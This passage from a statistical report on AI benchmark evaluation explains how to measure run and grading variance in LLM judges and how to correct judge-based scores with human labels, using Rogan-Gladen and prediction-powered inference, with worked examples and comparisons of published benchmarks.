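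### Studies that measured both kinds of variance

An evaluator deciding how often to grade needs the ratio of V_grade to V_run. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems answer 120 expert questions about office documents. They collected three sets of answers from each system and graded each set three times, with three judge models voting on every claim. The only other pair of figures in the table comes from *MM-ToolSandBox*. Both columns give standard deviations of the benchmark's total score, in points out of 100.

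| Benchmark and system | Standard deviation across new runs | Standard deviation across new gradings of the same runs | Implied V_grade / V_run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents, GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Office documents, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Office documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Tool use, GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Tool use, Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 | cannot be estimated |

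The ratios for office documents account for Shaik and colleagues averaging three gradings before comparing runs. They concluded that evaluators should collect more answers instead of regrading the same ones. However, their judge had the unusually easy task of deciding whether an answer stated a given claim, and many of its errors cancelled out across 5,414 claims.

Grading noise was relatively larger on the tool-use benchmark, but the ratio of 1.6 is very uncertain. It comes from three runs and three gradings, and *MM-ToolSandBox* labels the GPT-5.4 configuration differently in the two tests.

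The closest match to PaperBench comes from *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, which describes agents that have one hour to reproduce a figure from a paper. The researchers took 16 groups of eight runs, each group on a single task, and graded every run eight times with two versions of the judge. One version used a rubric written for the task and the other a general prompt. They then calculated what share of the variance within each group was judge noise. Under the model, that share after *K* passes is

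(V_grade/*K*) / (V_run + V_grade/*K*).

The judge with the general prompt needed eight passes to reach the noise share that the judge with the rubric reached in three. Since the share depends only on V_grade/(*K* × V_run), the rubric must have cut the ratio of grading to run variance to about three eighths of its value under the general prompt. The team averaged three passes per run when it used the scores for training.

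That study also found that runs of the same task are hard to rank. Two gradings by the rubric judge had an average Kendall's τ of 0.66, so they put about 83% of pairs of runs in the same order. Two human experts reached only 0.30. The team had chosen tasks on which its two judges disagreed, so agreement on typical tasks is probably higher.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times and got a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point index. Formal verification, which tests whether the agent reached a correct final state, accounted for 60.5% of the variance. The remaining 40% or so is only an upper limit on the judge's contribution, because the judge scored different work in each run. Of the benchmark's 32 test cases, 16 passed verification in some runs and failed in others, 15 always passed, and one always failed.

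*MiroEval* (2026) and *DAComp* (2025) measured grading noise alone. *MiroEval* graded reports from four research systems on 30 tasks three times, and the systems' overall scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points. If the noise on different tasks is independent, the standard deviation for a single report is about 1.6 to 3.3 points. *DAComp* graded the same outputs of data-analysis agents eight times, and the standard deviations were below 0.35.

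If PaperBench's judge were as noisy as *MiroEval*'s, grading would explain between 5% and 20% of the variance between o1's runs. This comparison is speculative, because a replication contains far more material than a report and the grades on its rubric items may change together. But it suggests that differences like the one between 44.8 and 9.8 come mostly from the agent.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) used the variation between runs to judge the effect of a change in the evaluation itself. Its agents reproduce social-science results from a description of the method, and the team ran 20 papers three times each. Giving the agents a coarser description lowered the papers' grades by about a third of a grade step on average, which was within the spread between repeated runs. The shift could still be real, because averaging over papers reduces the noise. An evaluator should compare an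 average shift with its standard error, not with the spread of single runs.

### Another grading pass or another run

Extra runs reduce both kinds of variance, but they cost more than extra passes. Let each run cost C_run and each grading pass C_grade. For a fixed set of papers, an evaluation with *P* × *R* runs costs *PR*(C_run + *K* × C_grade), and its variance is (V_run + V_grade/*K*)/(*PR*). Multiplying the two removes *PR*:

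cost × variance = (V_run + V_grade/*K*) × (C_run + *K* × C_grade).

The best *K* is the one that makes this product smallest. Expanding it gives two terms that don't depend on *K*, one that grows with *K* (*K* × V_run × C_grade) and one that shrinks (V_grade × C_run/*K*). The sum is smallest when the last two are equal, so

best *K* = √[(C_run / C_grade) × (V_grade / V_run)].

The best number of grading passes per run does not depend on the number of papers or runs, so an evaluator with a larger budget should keep the same number of passes and add runs.

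Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run by o1 cost $400 and that grading it cost $66, so a run cost about six times as much as a grading pass. If V_grade is a tenth of V_run, the formula gives 0.8, so one pass is best. If the two variances are equal, it gives 2.5, and two or three passes are equally good. The next table shows the cost of reaching the same precision with different numbers of passes, relative to the cost with one.

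| Passes per run | V_grade is a tenth of V_run | V_grade is a third of V_run | V_grade equals V_run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Grading every run a second time is worth the cost when V_grade/V_run is greater than 2 × C_grade/C_run. At PaperBench's 2025 prices, this threshold is 0.33. The total variance between o1's runs is 53, so the judge's total scores for the same submission would need a standard deviation of at least 3.7 points to reach the threshold.

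Choosing wrongly between a second grading pass and more runs matters little near the threshold and more away from it. For o1's 60 runs, a second pass would have cost about $4,000, the price of eight or nine more runs with one pass each. If V_grade is a tenth of V_run, the second pass reduces the variance of the mean score by about 5% and the extra runs reduce it by about 12%. If V_grade equals V_run, the second pass reduces it by 25% and the extra runs still reduce it by about 12%.

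The calculation looks different for *Into the Unknown*, which reports 1,943 hours to generate its 135 submissions and 63 hours to evaluate them. That is about 14 hours to generate each submission and 28 minutes to evaluate it. If costs are proportional to time and the 28 minutes refer to one pass, four passes are the best choice when V_grade is about half of V_run. If the 28 minutes cover all four passes, four are best when V_grade is only about an eighth of V_run. Time is a crude measure of cost, especially as some runs used eight GPUs, but four passes seem reasonable for such expensive runs.

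The benchmark has no estimate of V_run because each agent made only one submission per research direction. Lee and colleagues relaunched agents up to five times to review and improve their work, but each relaunch continued in the same workspace. A flawed plan from the first round could survive all five, so the rounds count as one run. The spread of scores across papers still gives a valid standard error for an agent's average, because each score already includes its own run and grading noise.

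The formula for the best *K* applies to an agent's average score. Further runs don't help an evaluator who needs the right verdict on one submission, such as whether its results are fabricated, because they produce different submissions. They also don't help when a score is the training reward for one run, as in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. In these cases V_run is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and only more accurate or repeated grading helps.

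An evaluator can measure V_grade before choosing *K* by regrading a small sample of submissions. Regrading 20 of o1's 60 submissions would have cost about $1,300, less than 5% of the combined cost of the runs and the original grading. The sample should include both strong and weak submissions, because a judge that grades nearly empty folders consistently may be much less consistent on partly working code.

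### Comparing two agents under one judge

If one judge grades two agents on the same papers, subtracting their scores paper by paper removes effects common to both scores, including the difficulty of the paper and the severity of the judge.

On a rubric of yes-or-no items, severity cancels only partly, because a judge's errors also shrink the gap between the agents, as described earlier.

If the agents have the same run and grading variances, the average difference has a variance of

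V_difference/*P* + 2(V_run + V_grade/*K*)/(*PR*),

where V_difference is how much the agents' relative strength truly varies from paper to paper. Run effects don't cancel, because the two agents' runs are separate attempts.

In PaperBench's published runs with the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.6 points more than o1 and scored higher on 15 of the 20 papers. The standard error of that difference is 2.6 points if we treat the two agents' paper averages as unrelated samples. Pairing them by paper reduces it to 2.0, because papers that were hard for one agent tended to be hard for the other. For a comparison limited to these 20 papers, the standard error is 1.3. Claude's lead is more than twice the standard error in all three cases.

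Detecting smaller gaps takes many more runs. A gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 fixed papers and a standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs, three runs per paper for each agent are enough to detect a gap of about 3.7 points. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points, such as the one between Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in Qwen's 2026 figures, would take seven runs per paper, and detecting a gap of one point would take 42.

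The spread between runs may be quite different for agents that score around 90. Strong agents may fail less often, but each failure lowers their average more. If one run in 60 crashes and scores 0 instead of 90, the agent's average falls by 1.5 points.

The number of runs needed rises with the square of the required precision on any benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), who ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to grade the code, so all of this variation comes from the agents.

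Pairing also does not remove the judge-by-agent interaction. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of agents that search the web, o3 and GPT-5 each graded the same research agent running on four models, eight times. For three of the models, the two judges' average scores differed by at most about two points. For o4-mini, GPT-5's average was about five points lower than o3's, because GPT-5 often failed answers that buried a correct result among irrelevant material. The size of o4-mini's deficit therefore depended on the judge, even though every comparison was paired.

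The eight passes did not reduce the five-point shift between the two judges. Each judge's scores had a standard deviation of about one point or less across its passes, so each judge's average was already precise. All four models kept their ranks, but a five-point shift is larger than many gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

An evaluator can look for such an interaction by having a second judge regrade a sample of every agent's work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by research agents, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. It compared the two judges' integrity verdicts item by item and tested whether the difference varied with the company behind the agent. The tests either treated the submission as the unit of analysis or allowed for related verdicts within a submission.

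The second judge differed from the first in harness and file access as well as model, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the judge's vendor. The second judge also graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once because of cost, so a disagreement between the judges on any one of those could be ordinary grading noise.

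## Correcting a score for judge error and reporting its uncertainty

Extra runs and grading passes make a score more precise, but they don't bring it closer to what human experts would give. Bringing it closer requires human verdicts on some of the agents' work and a formula that uses them to correct the judge's scores on the rest. The two main formulas for this can give very different answers from the same human verdicts.

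### What judge errors do to a pass rate

As described earlier, the pass rate that a judge reports depends on its two error rates:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate.

PaperBench's o3-mini judge agreed with human graders on 83% of JudgeEval's items, so suppose that it wrongly fails 17% of the items an agent meets and wrongly passes 17% of those it doesn't. An agent that meets 21% of the items would then score 0.21 × 0.83 + 0.79 × 0.17, or about 31%, and more than two fifths of that score would come from items it did not meet.

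| True score | Score from a judge with 17% error rates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 21% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 83% |

When the judge's false-pass rate *f* and false-fail rate *g* are both 17%, differences between agents shrink to 66% of their true size (1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66), so the judge overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. The two errors cancel when an agent's true pass rate is *f*/(*f* + *g*). That rate is 50% when the error rates are equal, but a judge with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10% overrates every agent below 75%.

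The formula also limits the error rates a judge could have had, given the score it produced. A judge that fails 17% of met items cannot give an average score above 83, even to perfect work, unless it passes nearly everything, including unmet items. By the same reasoning, whichever judge produced the 93.0 that Qwen reported for its own model in 2026 must have failed at most about 7% of the items the model met.

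On a weighted rubric, the error rates must be weighted the same way as the score, because a judge that makes most of its mistakes on heavily weighted items distorts the score more than you would expect from its overall accuracy.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, a different team from that of *Into the Unknown*) applies it to model judges. In the example, (0.309 − 0.17)/0.66 recovers the true 21%.

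In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from items that humans have also graded. Suppose the judge graded *N* of the agent's items, and humans found *n*₀ unmet and *n*₁ met items in a separate sample. If *s* is the measured rate and *m* the corrected one, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*N* + (1 − *m*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *m*² *g*(1 − *g*)/*n*₁] / (1 − *f* − *g*)².

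The last two terms in the brackets account for uncertainty in the error rates. Dividing by (1 − *f* − *g*)² magnifies all three terms, because the correction scales the noise along with the score.

With 1,000 judged items and 100 human-labelled items of each kind, the corrected score in the example has a standard error of 5.2 points and a 95% interval of about 11% to 31%. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 31% with an interval of 28% to 34%, which is narrower but does not contain the true value. Judging unlimited items would reduce the standard error only to 4.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

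For a weak agent, errors on unmet items matter most, so the evaluator should label more of those. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest first labelling about 10 items of each kind, then choosing *n*₀/*n*₁ close to (1/*s* − 1) × √(*f*/*g*). In the example, this means labelling 138 unmet and 62 met items, which lowers the standard error from 5.2 to 4.7 points.

The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and have humans grade 200 of the agent's items, chosen at random, which would give a standard error of 2.9 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human grading with the same number of labels. If the judge is equally accurate on met and unmet items, it must be right on more than about 85% of them, and PaperBench's judge is slightly below that. At 90% accuracy, the correction beats human grading only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

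They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. These calculations treat items as independent, but items from the same submission are not, so the real uncertainty of these estimates is larger.

A correction can also make a score less accurate when the judge's two errors nearly cancel. In the example, an agent with a true rate of 45% would score about 47%, a bias of two points. Correcting the score with 200 human labels would replace that bias with a standard error of nearly five points.

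### Where the correction fails

PaperBench's weakest agent, built on o3-mini, scored 2.6%, so the judge's false-pass rate on its work was at most about 2.6%, even if the agent met none of the items. A judge that passed 17% of unmet items would have given at least 17% to an empty folder. The next table shows three published scores after the Rogan-Gladen correction at different false-pass rates, with the false-fail rate held at 17%.

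| Agent | Published score | Corrected, *f* = 0% | *f* = 2.6% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 15.1 | 6.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 4.4 | −5.8 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | −10.1 | −21.8 |

Claude's corrected score is anywhere from 6% to 25%, depending on the judge's error rate, which nobody measured on Claude's submissions, and it is uncertain whether the correction should raise or lower the score.

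JudgeEval's replications probably led to more false passes because many started from the original authors' code. An unmet item is harder to spot in a folder full of relevant code than in one where the agent wrote almost nothing. Submissions without a reproduction script also fail every Execution and Result Match item automatically. The judge's error rates therefore depend on the kind of submission as well as on the judge.

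In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured such differences. Two judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Fiedler summarised each judge's quality with Youden's *J* = 1 − *f* − *g*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
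|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

On biology, both judges graded Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a high-confidence result in favour of the wrong model.

A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same *J*. The agents stay in the same order, and the gaps between them grow. Suppose two agents both meet 40% of the items and the judge fails 10% of met items for both, but it passes 10% of agent A's unmet items and 20% of agent B's. The measured scores are 42 and 48. A shared correction with *f* = 15% changes them to 36 and 44, which widens a false gap from six points to eight. In Fiedler's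 simulations, the shared correction was worse than using raw scores when *J* differed enough between two models.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* and its confidence interval. The interval must include zero to justify sharing error rates between models, but this does not prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample gives a wide interval that can include zero even when the true values of *J* differ.

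With too few human labels, the correction can also produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. On the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main figures.

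Some evaluators replace a negative result with zero, as Kim and colleagues did when they corrected their estimate of how often two reviewers of a paper make similar points. This removes an impossible number but can hide its cause. A negative score far outside the margin of error, like o3-mini's −21.8, is evidence that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of submission.

### Prediction-powered inference

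Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating error rates. The judge grades every submission, humans also grade a random part of them, and the evaluator adds the average difference between human and judge:

corrected score = judge's average over all submissions + average of (human − judge) over the checked ones.

Suppose an agent has 60 submissions, with an average of 33 from the judge. Experts grade six of them, chosen at random.

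| Checked submission | Judge | Human | Human − judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 30 | −14 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| 3 | 37 | 30 | −7 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | −11 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| 6 | 29 | 22 | −7 |
| Average | 31 | 21 | −10 |

The corrected score is 33 − 10 = 23. The six differences have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the standard error is

3.9 × √(1/6 − 1/60) ≈ 1.5 points.

The 1/60 appears because the six checked submissions are part of the 60. With only six differences, a 95% interval extends about 2.57 standard errors either way, from 19 to 27. The human grades alone would give an average of 21 and an interval of about 11 to 31. Adding the judge's scores narrows the interval because the judge's error is similar across submissions that differ widely in quality.

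The interval is for the score that experts would have given these 60 submissions, and it accounts for the random choice of the six they checked. To estimate how the agent would do in new runs on the same papers, the evaluator must add the variance between runs. With o1's standard deviation of 7.3 points, this raises the standard error from 1.5 to about 1.8.

At the expert rate Starace and colleagues assumed, the six human gradings would cost $7,200, almost twice as much as having the judge grade all 60 submissions.

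The method doesn't assume any particular reason for the judge's errors, and the judge's error rates may differ between submissions. However, the checked submissions must be a random sample of the submissions being scored. Six gradings of one agent's work cannot correct another agent's score, so a fair comparison needs human grading of both agents' work.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

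corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average over all submissions − judge's average over the checked ones).

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ for this estimate is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from judge scores. In the example, the slope is 0.82 and the corrected score is 21 + 0.82 × 2, or 22.6. A noisy judge gets a small λ, so its errors have little effect on the corrected score. Six submissions are too few to estimate λ well, so the ordinary method is reasonable for samples this small.

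### Why the two methods disagree

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, correcting the judges with human votes on a random 10% of each pair's 414 to 494 comparisons. The table gives win rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

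| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that covers most of the possible range gives almost no information about which model is better. The PPI++ intervals are little better than those from human votes alone, since about 45 votes would already give a 90% interval roughly 0.25 wide. The judges added practically nothing because their *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, and no statistical method can extract much information from judges that weak.

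Lee, Zeng and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen correction despite its larger variance, because it still works when the true pass rate in the human-labelled sample differs from that in the submissions being scored. Suppose a judge has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, and the agent meets 50% of the items. The judge passes 60%. If the human labels come from older submissions that met only 25% of the items, the judge passes 45% of those, which is 20 points too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts these 20 points from 60% and gets 40%, while Rogan-Gladen gets the correct 50%.

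That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both samples, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test and on PaperBench's weak agents. Fiedler found PPI++ steadier in simulations, where it used labels from each model's own answers.

JudgeEval shows how far apart the two methods' results can be when neither assumption holds. The o3-mini judge had a precision and a recall of 0.83 each, so it passed about as many items as the human graders did. Because its average difference from them was close to zero, prediction-powered inference would leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at about 21.0. The Rogan-Gladen correction would cut it to 6.1. Neither number is fit to publish as a corrected score, because JudgeEval's replications are not a sample of Claude's submissions and the judge evidently behaves differently on the two sets.

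For research benchmarks, the best plan is to sample each agent's own submissions at random for human grading and use prediction-powered inference to correct the judge's scores. If the only human labels come from other submissions, it is better to publish the raw score with the range of corrected scores under plausible judge error rates.

Whichever method evaluators choose, they should calculate the uncertainty by paper. Kim and colleagues did this by repeatedly resampling their 82 papers. Each time, they also drew new values for the judge's two error rates, according to how many human labels each rate was based on, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The spread of the 10,000 results gives the interval. The same calculation on JudgeEval would use only five papers, so its interval would be wide.

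### Which submissions to check by hand

A purely random sample is simple but can waste expert hours on submissions whose scores are hardly in doubt. Evaluators can instead check some kinds of submission more often, provided they choose the sampling probabilities in advance and weight the results accordingly.

Suppose the main judge and a second judge disagree strongly on 10 of an agent's 60 submissions. Experts grade five of those 10 and five of the other 50, and find that the main judge was on average 16 points too generous in the disputed group and two points too generous in the rest. A plain average of the ten differences would lower the agent's score by nine points. The right correction weights each group by its size, which gives (10 × 16 + 50 × 2)/60, or 4.3 points.

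Submissions deserve extra checks if grading passes or judges disagree on them, or if their scores are close to a pass mark or surprisingly high. Evaluators should also check more work by agents from the same company as the judge, because self-preference would raise those scores without causing disagreement between passes.

Checking only suspicious submissions and applying their average error to the others would bias the correction. High scores are often high partly because the judge overscored the work, so the average error among the top ten would overstate how much the judge overscored the rest.

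A strict pass rule calls for a different choice, because a single wrong verdict can decide the result. In *Into the Unknown*, experts could check all 21 submissions that passed the integrity rubric and a random sample of the 114 that failed. The sample matters because nobody knows how many failures were false alarms. Even if experts checked 30 failures and confirmed them all, almost 10% of the failures could still be false alarms (the 95% upper limit), or about 11 of the 114.

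### Keeping scores comparable over time

A benchmark that runs for years will eventually have to replace its judge. Evaluators can delay this by keeping the judge's exact version, prompt, reasoning effort, file selection and harness unchanged. PaperBench uses the January 31, 2025 version of o3-mini with high reasoning effort as its judge, and a dated version of GPT-4o to extract the verdicts.

The provider may change something else even when the judge's version is fixed, so evaluators also need an anchor set, a small group of saved submissions that they regrade on a schedule. Sunkavalli had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end. These checks revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn partway through the study.

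A larger anchor set can measure shifts in severity. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes between judge versions, and detecting the smallest change required about 100. The number of anchors needed depends on how much the change in score varies across submissions. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, 20 anchors give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 2.5 points.

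Anchors can also convert scores from one judge version to another. Under the pass-rate formula, both judges' scores are straight-line functions of the true score, so each is a straight-line function of the other. Suppose that the old judge gave a weak group of anchors 20 on average and a strong group 80, and the new judge gives them 14 and 83. A new agent's 90 from the new judge then corresponds to

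20 + (90 − 14) × (80 − 20)/(83 − 14) ≈ 86

from the old one. Subtracting the average shift alone would have been wrong, because the new judge also spreads the scores more widely. The conversion becomes unreliable for agents much stronger than any anchor, so evaluators should add recent submissions to the set as agents improve.

Human grades for the anchors are especially valuable because they don't change when the judge does. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Calibration reduced a false drop between judge versions from 133 points to 0.1, and in the worst case it reduced the share of essays a judge wrongly failed at a cutoff from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays, so a single submission's score can be wrong even when the converted average is accurate.

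When the judge changes, the safest option is to have the new judge regrade all the old submissions. Every score then comes from the same judge, so no conversion is needed, but this requires saved copies of the executed submissions and their logs. A leaderboard should keep the old scores, labelled with the old judge, so that readers can see how much of an apparent improvement came from the change of judge.

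### What a report should state

A reader needs to know what judged the work, how the verdicts became a score, how often the judge agreed with people, and what the margin of error covers. The table shows which of these each benchmark reports.

| A report should state | PaperBench | *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, exact version and settings | Yes, though its two descriptions of the prompt differ | Model, harness and reasoning effort, but no dated version in the set-up section |
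| Grading passes per submission | Not stated, apparently one | Four |
| Rule for combining passes, including ties | Not needed with one pass | Three of four must pass and a tie fails, but the set-up section describes an average |
| Agreement with humans by item type | F1 for each of three types, on five papers | Agreement on three broad questions, not by item type |
| False-pass and false-fail rates | Overall precision and recall only | No |
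| Agreement between human graders | No | No |
| Corrected score | No | No |
| What the interval includes | One standard error over three runs | No interval on the main results |

Starace and colleagues give more detail on the judge's accuracy, and they tested the judge on the type of task it scores. But correcting a PaperBench score would require error rates measured on agents' own submissions, separately for each item type. The published standard errors don't account for the judge's bias or the choice of papers.

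*Into the Unknown* is more thorough about repeat grading and publishes the agents' trajectories, so others can examine the work. Its main gap is that it has no human check of the integrity rubric. It also gives no margin of error for its main results, although it reports intervals for its studies of consistency and expert agreement.

The paper also contains two slightly different sets of scores for some agents. These are the shares of direction-specific items passed.

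| Agent | Results table | Analysis of execution time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.76% | 52.55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.25% | 45.09% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.86% | 54.13% |

Parts of that analysis refer to 105 submissions instead of 135. It also describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with submissions that passed the integrity checks, but the results table lists three such agents. The text probably dates from an earlier round of grading, before the last two agents were added. The differences are small, about one point, but without a version label on each set of scores, readers cannot tell whether a new judge, a revised rubric or ordinary grading noise caused them.
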